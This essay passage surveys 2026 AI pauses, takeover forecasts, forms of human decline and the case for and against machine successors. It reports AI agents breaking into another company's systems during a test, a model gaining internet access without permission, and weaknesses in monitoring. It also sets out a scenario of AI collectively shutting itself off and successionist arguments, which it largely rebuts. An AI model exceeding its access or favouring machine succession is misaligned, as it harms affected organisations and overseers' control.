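Vinge, like Moravec, thought competition made it hopeless to try to slow AI development, even if every government feared the result. AI companies did slow down several times in 2026, though briefly.

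In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models also acted outside their limits.

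OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted on October 1, after testing and repairing its defenses. It now trains its most advanced models with no internet access. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

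In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the leading companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to ensure that a superhuman AI researcher would share human aims, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

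Google's leaders meanwhile expected to speed up. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

The pauses are good evidence that people could still stop the most advanced AI systems in 2026, and that a company would accept some loss to do so. They had little effect on the timetable, because an 11-day pause moves each date in the extrapolation by at most 11 days. A lasting slowdown would have a much larger effect. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, AI would reach a working year in November 2030 instead of summer 2028. Nearly all the leading companies would have to take part, because the table uses the best model from any of them.

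### Forecasts of dominance itself

Almost all these forecasts are about ability. tportal noted in *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* that the AI Futures Project's revision at the end of 2025 gave new dates for automated coding and superintelligence but none for AI's possible dominance over humanity. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute questions described above don't mention control either, and a machine could assemble the model car while still obeying its owner.

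Journalists have occasionally put a date on machine dominance. Mic ran the headline *By 2045, Humans May No Longer Be the Top Species on Earth*, but the article says machines would not take over overnight, because they would depend on billions of people to develop and maintain them. The AI Impacts survey came closer to a proper forecast. It asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years, and the median answer was 5 percent. That question combines two very different outcomes and leaves out any future in which machines are in charge and people live well.

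The most alarming recent forecast comes from Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would lose control of its future during 2027. Both judgments depend on AI automating its own research, then developing goals that people don't share, and then overcoming human efforts to stop it. Time horizons and benchmark scores are evidence mainly about the first step.

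Forecasters could ask about control more directly by estimating, for example, when a large AI system will first keep running for a month after its owners and their government have both ordered it to stop. That question has a clear answer, unlike the question of when machines become Jastrow's "emergent form of life". The event could happen long before or long after machines match people at every kind of work.

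## Human decline, human flourishing and the value of machine successors

Humanity could decline in at least four ways. People could die out, become fewer, lose skills they have now, or lose control of their future. Machine dominance would necessarily bring only the loss of control, and all four could also happen without machines becoming dominant.

| Kind of decline | How it could happen without machine dominance | How machines could be dominant without it |
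|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An asteroid kills everyone | Machines rule people and look after them |
| Falling numbers | Couples have fewer than two children on average | Machines encourage large families, as farmers do with cattle |
| Loss of skill | Drivers rely on satellite navigation and forget how to read maps | People practice skills for their own sake |
| Loss of control | A dictator takes power | Not possible |

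### Estimates of extinction

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power within 100 years was 5 percent. The mean was about 14 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. The answers also depended on the wording. When the question had no deadline, the median was still 5 percent, but it was 10 percent among researchers whose version named people's inability to control AI as the cause. These two medians are inconsistent, because AI can't be more likely to cause a disaster in one particular way than in any way at all.

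In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone. It brought together experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and rewarded them for persuading one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer. They finished just before ChatGPT appeared, so their forecasts are now old.

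Individuals disagree even more. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The guests disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts rather than values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to fix problems as they appear, partly with AI assistants that protect their users from other AI. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would require software that never makes a serious mistake.

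Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding is encouraging because evidence can settle disagreements about causes more easily than disagreements about values. But Yampolskiy expects the decisive evidence to be an irreversible disaster. Until such evidence exists, a number such as 5 percent is someone's judgment rather than a measurement, so averaging the numbers and treating the result as a known risk would be a mistake.

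AI could also cause human extinction without machines becoming dominant. Terrorists might use an obedient model to design a virus. Or a machine might kill everyone before it could maintain itself, and then break down.

### Falling numbers

The world's population will probably start to fall this century, whatever happens with AI. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations projected that it would rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gave an 80 percent chance that the peak would come before 2100. It also projected much steeper declines in some countries, with China falling from 1.4 billion people to about 630 million by 2100.

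Birth rates are falling mainly because women have more schooling and better contraception, and because children cost more to raise in cities than on farms. These causes are well known and have little to do with intelligent machines. In more than half of all countries, women already average fewer than the 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady in the long run.

Low birth rates would take a very long time to cause extinction. Suppose women everywhere had 1.5 children each. Each generation would then be about 71 percent as large as the one before, and a population of 10 billion would take 27 generations to fall to a million:

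generations = log 10,000 / log (2.1 / 1.5) ≈ 27

That is about 800 years, which gives people plenty of time to decide to have more children. A shrinking population may still help machines gain influence, because countries short of workers have more reason to use robots. South Korea, where the fertility rate was 0.75 children per woman in 2024, also has the most industrial robots per factory worker of any country.

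### Loss of skill

There is better evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterward, they did so in 22.4 percent of the examinations they still did without AI.

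The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the clinics became busier, so AI may not explain the whole drop. But two randomized experiments suggest a similar effect. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different ways to practice mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without one, but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did little or no harm to exam scores.

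Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who could not. The AI group finished slightly faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations did better on the quiz than those who mostly had it write the code.

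Machines can also make people more skillful. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it improved after a machine beat one of the best players in 2016. The professionals studied the machine's moves and then had to play without it, whereas the Turkish students could copy an answer and move on. The effect of AI on skill therefore depends a good deal on whether people still have a reason to practice.

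Losing some skills matters little. Few people miss being able to shoe a horse, for example. The loss matters more when the machine that takes over the task might fail, or when people need the skill to check its work. A society that could no longer judge its machines' work would find it harder to stay in charge of them, even if its laws gave people every power they have now.

### Three accounts of a good life

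To decide whether people would flourish under machine rule, it helps to separate three things they want from life: welfare, achievement and self-government. Welfare includes happiness, health and getting what they want. Achievement means doing difficult and worthwhile things. Self-government means that people can run their own lives and decide together how their society should work.

The philosopher Robert Nozick showed how a person could feel happy without accomplishing anything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give anyone the experience of writing a great novel while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had written it. A person can also be happy and accomplished without governing anything, as many court composers were.

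The table compares a future where machines rule and keep people well, one where people merge with machines, and one where people stay in charge.

| | Welfare | Achievement | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines keep people well | High for as long as the machines are generous | Games, art and family life, with little effect on the wider world | In private matters only |
| People merge with machines | Hard to predict | Possibly very high, if the human part contributes | Depends on who controls the hardware and software |
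| People stay in charge | Depends on how people share the wealth | Much like the first case, unless people keep some work for themselves | High for those who share in the power |

### People as household pets

The household pets in Ralph Burhoe's question can live very well by the standard of welfare. Many dogs get medical care and affection and never have to earn a living, though they have no more say than cattle in when they breed or die.

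Moravec described a grander version in an interview for Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995). Companies run by robots would become so productive that governments could tax them and pay everyone a pension from birth. People would program the companies to obey the law. When Platt suggested that the companies would look for loopholes, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said that writing its laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He expected it to fail in the long run, after a bankrupt company left its robots unsupervised in space.

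Teslo criticizes the idea of handing control to a benevolent AI, which would offer such a life without the pretense that people were in charge. The blogger Scott Alexander favors a version of this handover, provided people are first convinced that the AI shares their aims. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and how people could ever be sure about the AI.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, offers some defense of a future in which machines keep humans as pets. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that most people already have no influence over atomic bombs or governments, and that they can control their own lives and families much more easily than the universe. If he is right, the average person would lose little in such a future.

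He is right about the average person acting alone, but voters together can remove a government that treats them badly, which pets cannot do to their owners. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's mood. People under benevolent machines would be in the same position, even if the machines never interfered with them.

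The threat to human achievement comes mostly from what machines can do, so keeping control would not remove it. If machines could cure every disease faster than people could, human medical research would be a hobby no matter who was in charge. People in charge could reserve some jobs for themselves, but a surgeon might find it hard to take pride in an operation that a machine would have done better.

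Chess offers a partial answer, since people still play it and admire those who play it well, decades after machines surpassed human players. The same is harder to imagine for firefighters or doctors, whose achievement consists largely of being needed.

### Merging and staying in charge

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that merging with machines is the best way for people to avoid a conflict with them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his 2017 essay "The Merge", in which he says that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore wanted people and machines to become one team. He said the merger might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He also told an interviewer that he would love to have his brain uploaded.

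If a person merged with a machine did some of the thinking, her achievements would be partly her own, and they could be far greater than anything possible now. This is uncertain because the links between brains and computers are so slow. Her ability to govern herself would depend on who controlled the machine part. A company that could update part of her mind would have more power over her than any employer has had over its staff.

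Merging might also change what people care about. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's *Mind Children* for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) suggested that a human being who could not die might not be human at all. In his view, readers can connect with *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across the centuries because they share the characters' helplessness in the face of death, which an immortal reader would not. He may be right about those works, but most people would probably accept feeling less for *Hamlet* in exchange for not dying.

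People keep the most self-government if they stay in charge, but only a few owners or officials may hold that control. Everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of those few, much as they would have under machine rule. A few human rulers could even be worse than machines, since people are capable of cruelty and a machine might be built without it.

Human control could also be bad for the machines. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) points out that employing a conscious AI might amount to forced labor. It cites Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who argues that robots should remain tools and that building a fully autonomous, conscious one is neither necessary nor desirable. Following her advice would avoid the problem if engineers can tell which designs would be conscious, but if they can't, a happy human society might depend on the labor of machines that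 suffer.

### Whether dominant machines would keep people

If machines kept people as pets, people would benefit only as long as the machines wanted them. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, argues that dominant machines would have no reason to remove people. People live in the thin, wet layer at the Earth's surface, while in his view machines would do best in a cold vacuum, so the two need not compete for space. He adds that people already work very hard for AI while believing that it serves them. They build its data centers and power stations, mine its rare metals, and give up their evenings to improve it.

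The argument from habitat is weak for today's machines. Many data centers use water for cooling, and chip plants use large amounts of it. Cooling is harder in a vacuum, where machines can lose heat only by radiation. At 27 degrees Celsius, a flat panel that radiates from both sides loses at most about 900 watts per square meter, so a one-gigawatt data center in space would need more than a square kilometer of panels. Machines might eventually solve that problem, but until then the Earth's rivers, land and power lines would be as useful to them as to people.

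Stock's argument about servants holds only until robots can do the same work more cheaply than people. British horses reached the equivalent point after 1901. Stock himself imagines that within a century people will have trained robots to do everything people do, and machines would then need some other reason to keep people.

Machines might leave the Earth alone because they would give up so little by doing so. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which machines that had spread through the solar system would hardly miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, answered this argument in a 2024 essay. He compared it to asking a man with 170 billion dollars for 77 dollars, the same fraction. The man can easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to.

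*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists usefulness, beauty, historical importance and inherent moral worth as reasons a superintelligence might value people. But people could stop being useful, and historical interest may not protect the living, since preserving a few people could satisfy it. Moravec expected superintelligent robots to be as curious about people as people are about the origins of life, but he thought humanity would not last long once the robots wanted the Earth, and that they would later re-create people in a simulation. Only a machine that cared about people for their own sake would have a lasting reason to keep all of them alive and well, and whether a machine cared in this way would depend largely on how people had built it.

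Stock, who does not believe that machines will destroy humanity, also describes how they could. They would wait a hundred years while people put AI in charge of transport, trade, farming and electricity. Then the AI would turn itself off everywhere at once. The machines would not need weapons, because people would have forgotten how to live without them. The story depends on every AI system acting together and on no country keeping farms and power stations that people could run by hand. But it still illustrates well how a loss of skill that is harmless while the machines work could do great harm if they stopped.

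### The case for machine successors

Successionism is the view that it would be right or good for machines to succeed humanity. It goes further than Moravec's and Smith's predictions, since a person can expect machines to take over and still hope that they don't.

De Garis foresaw a political struggle over whether to build artilects. He called those in favor Cosmists, because he expected artilects to leave the Earth for the stars. He called their opponents Terras, and later Terrans, because they wanted people to remain dominant on Earth. A Cosmist might argue that humanity has a moral duty to begin the next stage of evolution, and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. De Garis considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there, but he saw that the Terrans might refuse because the artilects could come back.

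The Cosmists' argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Machines can have lives, or create things, at least as valuable as those of people.
2. Value counts equally wherever it occurs, so it does not matter in itself whether a being is human.
3. A future that machines direct would contain more value than one that people direct.
4. People ought to bring about the future with the most value, even if humanity ends.

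Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is said to have relied on the second premise when he called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with people. Musk has since moved some way toward Page's view. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success "for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main program and is then no longer needed.

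The premises are easiest to see in a utilitarian argument that ranks futures by their total wellbeing. If the resources that support one person with a wellbeing of 50 could instead run 100 simple programs with a wellbeing of 1 each, replacing the person would raise the total from 50 to 100. *Eigenism* (2026) presents this as a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

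*Eigenism* rejects this arithmetic, holding that wellbeing counts fully only when it is connected to a community, so mass copying adds little. If each further copy were worth half as much as the one before, for instance, the 100 programs together would be worth less than twice as much as the first. This objection applies to identical copies but not to a hundred different machines that have friends and write music for one another, which is closer to what many successionists imagine.

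### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

Moravec defended machine succession by appealing to kinship. When Platt said that machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec answered that robots would be "a continuation of us", and no more the end of humanity than children are the end of their parents. The comparison has some merit. Adopted children count as family because of how their parents raise them, and AI models learn language, ideas and habits from what people have written. But although parents usually hope that their children will outlive them, they don't usually hope that their children will displace them while they are still alive.

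Sutton put more weight on inevitability. In his interview with Patel, he argued that no government or organization can run the world for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will in time gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable.

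The last step has the same gap as Smith's tiger example, since an agent can be intelligent without having the means to act. Even if succession is inevitable, it does not follow that it is good. Death is also inevitable, but few people consider that a reason to die sooner.

Sutton gives a separate reason to welcome machine successors. He sees designed intelligence as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he called for people to meet it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He has also warned against keeping AI in an inferior position, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He says it is up to us whether to regard AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them.

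Patel replied that kinship would not be enough, since no one would be comfortable leaving the future to the Nazis just because they were human. He also compared enthusiasm for change in general to supporting any revolution against the tsar. He thought that people should treat AI as good parents treat their children, giving them sound values without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary, which is a large concession because it would allow people to refuse. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying elsewhere that people should not resist succession, even though AI might "displace us from existence".

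In the episode description for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an interview with Sutton, Daniel Faggella says his podcast is about what comes after humanity and how to define and create a "worthy successor". He means, roughly, a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

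Shapiro, who used to hold a similar view, says that this view treats humanity as inferior, unworthy and beyond improvement, and asks who is entitled to judge. He adds that being superior would not give machines a right to take over. This last point is convincing, since a surgeon's brilliance does not give them a right to govern the people who live near the hospital. Shapiro's description of Faggella as misanthropic seems less fair. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places Faggella among successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though it notes that he remains open to humanity being replaced.

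The more a successor surpasses people, the harder it is for them to apply Faggella's test and tell whether it is worthy. A machine seeking power would also have a strong reason to appear wise and kind until it gained that power.

Successionism seems to be uncommon even in San Francisco, according to Teslo, although she has overheard people there say that they would accept the end of humanity if something better took its place. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea spreads because it relieves a painful tension. People who are building a technology that they think might kill everyone can feel better by deciding that the result would be good anyway. This may well be true of some of them, but explaining why people believe something is not evidence against it, and critics of successionism may have comforting beliefs too.

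### Whether the machines would feel anything

If machines felt nothing, the first premise would be much weaker. Bostrom described the worst case in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "Disneyland without children", a world of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them. Someone who cares about welfare would have no reason to prefer such a world to an empty planet.

Moravec expected robots to say that they were conscious and to act as if they were, and he avoided the problem by asking how anyone could prove otherwise. Leithauser noticed a similar shortcut in *Mind Children*, where Moravec put "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks as names for two kinds of signal in a robot, then dropped the quotation marks. Language models have since made Moravec's test almost useless, because they learn from billions of sentences in which people describe their feelings and could describe feelings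 whether or not they had any.

A successionist can reply that sentience, the ability to feel, is not the only thing that matters. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that we should consider AI systems as possible persons without waiting for agreement about machine sentience, and no such agreement is in sight. Personhood could give a machine a strong claim to rights, but it does not give machines a claim to replace anyone, because one person's rights do not normally include removing another person.

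The uncertainty is also a reason to wait. If machine successors could flourish for a billion years, taking a century to study consciousness first would shorten that time by only one ten-millionth. If people were replaced by machines that turned out to feel nothing, all future flourishing would be lost, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

### The people already here

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, told Platt's readers that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Penrose called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific". Weizenbaum's comparison is unfair to Moravec's intentions, since Moravec wished nobody any harm. But he expected the takeover of the Earth to be "swift and painless", and even a painless death takes away the rest of someone's life. The fourth premise requires people alive during the takeover to give up everything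 so that others can have better lives.

Platt asked Moravec about people who did not want this future. Moravec first said that they would get used to it, and then that the market would give everyone a choice, since nobody would have to buy a robot. But someone who buys a robot to clean the floors has not agreed to the end of humanity, and neither has a neighbor who buys nothing.

A gentler succession would avoid most of this objection. People might gradually have fewer children, live long and happy lives, and leave the Earth to machines. No one would die early, and people who were never born would not exist to object.

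Even so, the living might lose something important. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they would live to a normal age, but that everyone else would die thirty days after them. He thought many people would lose interest in much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or writing novels, because these activities depend on people existing later. A successionist can answer that machines could carry on the work. Machines might read the novels, but they would have no use for a cancer cure. How much people would lose therefore depends on how much their successors cared about the same things.

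### Loyalty to one's own kind

The second premise is that favoring people because they are human is mere prejudice. Bernard Williams denied this in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who arrive and conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better without humanity. He thought that anyone who was persuaded and helped them would have misunderstood the situation, and that the right question to ask that person was "Which side are you on?"

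Sutton asks people to step outside humanity and consider the universe's perspective. Williams also denied that the universe has a perspective from which anyone could rank species. Williams thought that people who value human life do so because it is important to them, not because they overestimate its importance to the universe.

One objection is that racists also speak of loyalty to their own kind. Williams answered that racists have usually felt they needed a further excuse, such as false claims about intelligence, while "he's a human being" is a complete reason to help someone. This answer is not entirely satisfying, since a racist who made no excuses would still be wrong. But loyalty can be reasonable within limits. Parents may spend their money on their own children rather than on cleverer ones, but they may not steal from other children to do it. By the same reasoning, people could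 refuse to hand the Earth to superior machines and still owe those machines decent treatment.

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen argued, without appealing to loyalty, that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly more valuable. A museum that swapped each painting for a better one would misunderstand what it means to value a painting. Cohen's argument allows exceptions when the gain is large enough, so a successionist could reply that the gain from succession would be enormous. Sutton's claim that kinship with machines is a choice also helps his opponents, because it leaves people free not to regard machines as their children.

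### Replacing people and changing them

Most people who hope for a posthuman future want to become posthuman themselves, not to be replaced by other beings. Torres (2026), a philosopher and fierce critic of the technology industry, complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that recent articles by the statistician Olle Häggström and by Vox have made successionism look like the only threat to humanity. Successionists want to build new beings that would displace people. Others in the industry reject that, but want to upload their minds or redesign their bodies until they become a different species. Torres calls both views forms of pro-extinctionism.

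An earlier article by Torres (2025), *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example. When an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to transform their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Paleontologists similarly distinguish pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears because it has evolved into another, from true extinction, in which it leaves no descendants. If everyone alive chose to be uploaded, and the uploads really were the same people, *Homo sapiens* would be gone but no person would have died. Calling this extinction, as Truthdig does when it describes Altman's merger, is biologically accurate but ignores that most of what makes extinction terrible would be absent.

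Changing people differs morally from replacing them mainly in consent and survival. A person can decide to replace her failing memory with a chip, but nobody can decide for everyone else that machines should have the Earth. Changing people can still cause some of the same harms as replacing them. A copy of someone may not be the same person, and people who would rather stay as they are may be unable to compete for work or housing with those who have changed.

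Torres therefore doubts that the two will remain separate. Some enthusiasts hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that changed and unchanged people can share the world. Torres finds this implausible and considers the outcome obvious, because unchanged people would be useless to their superiors and would take up resources the superiors could use.

A weaker group can survive beside a much stronger one if the stronger one chooses to protect it. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose people live by hunting and gathering and have attacked visitors. They contribute nothing to the Indian economy, their island has some value, and the Indian navy could easily take it. They survive there because Indian law protects them and most Indians see no reason to change it. But many other peoples in their position lost their land and their lives to stronger neighbors who were fully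 human, so anyone who chose to stay unchanged would be right to want more protection than a promise.
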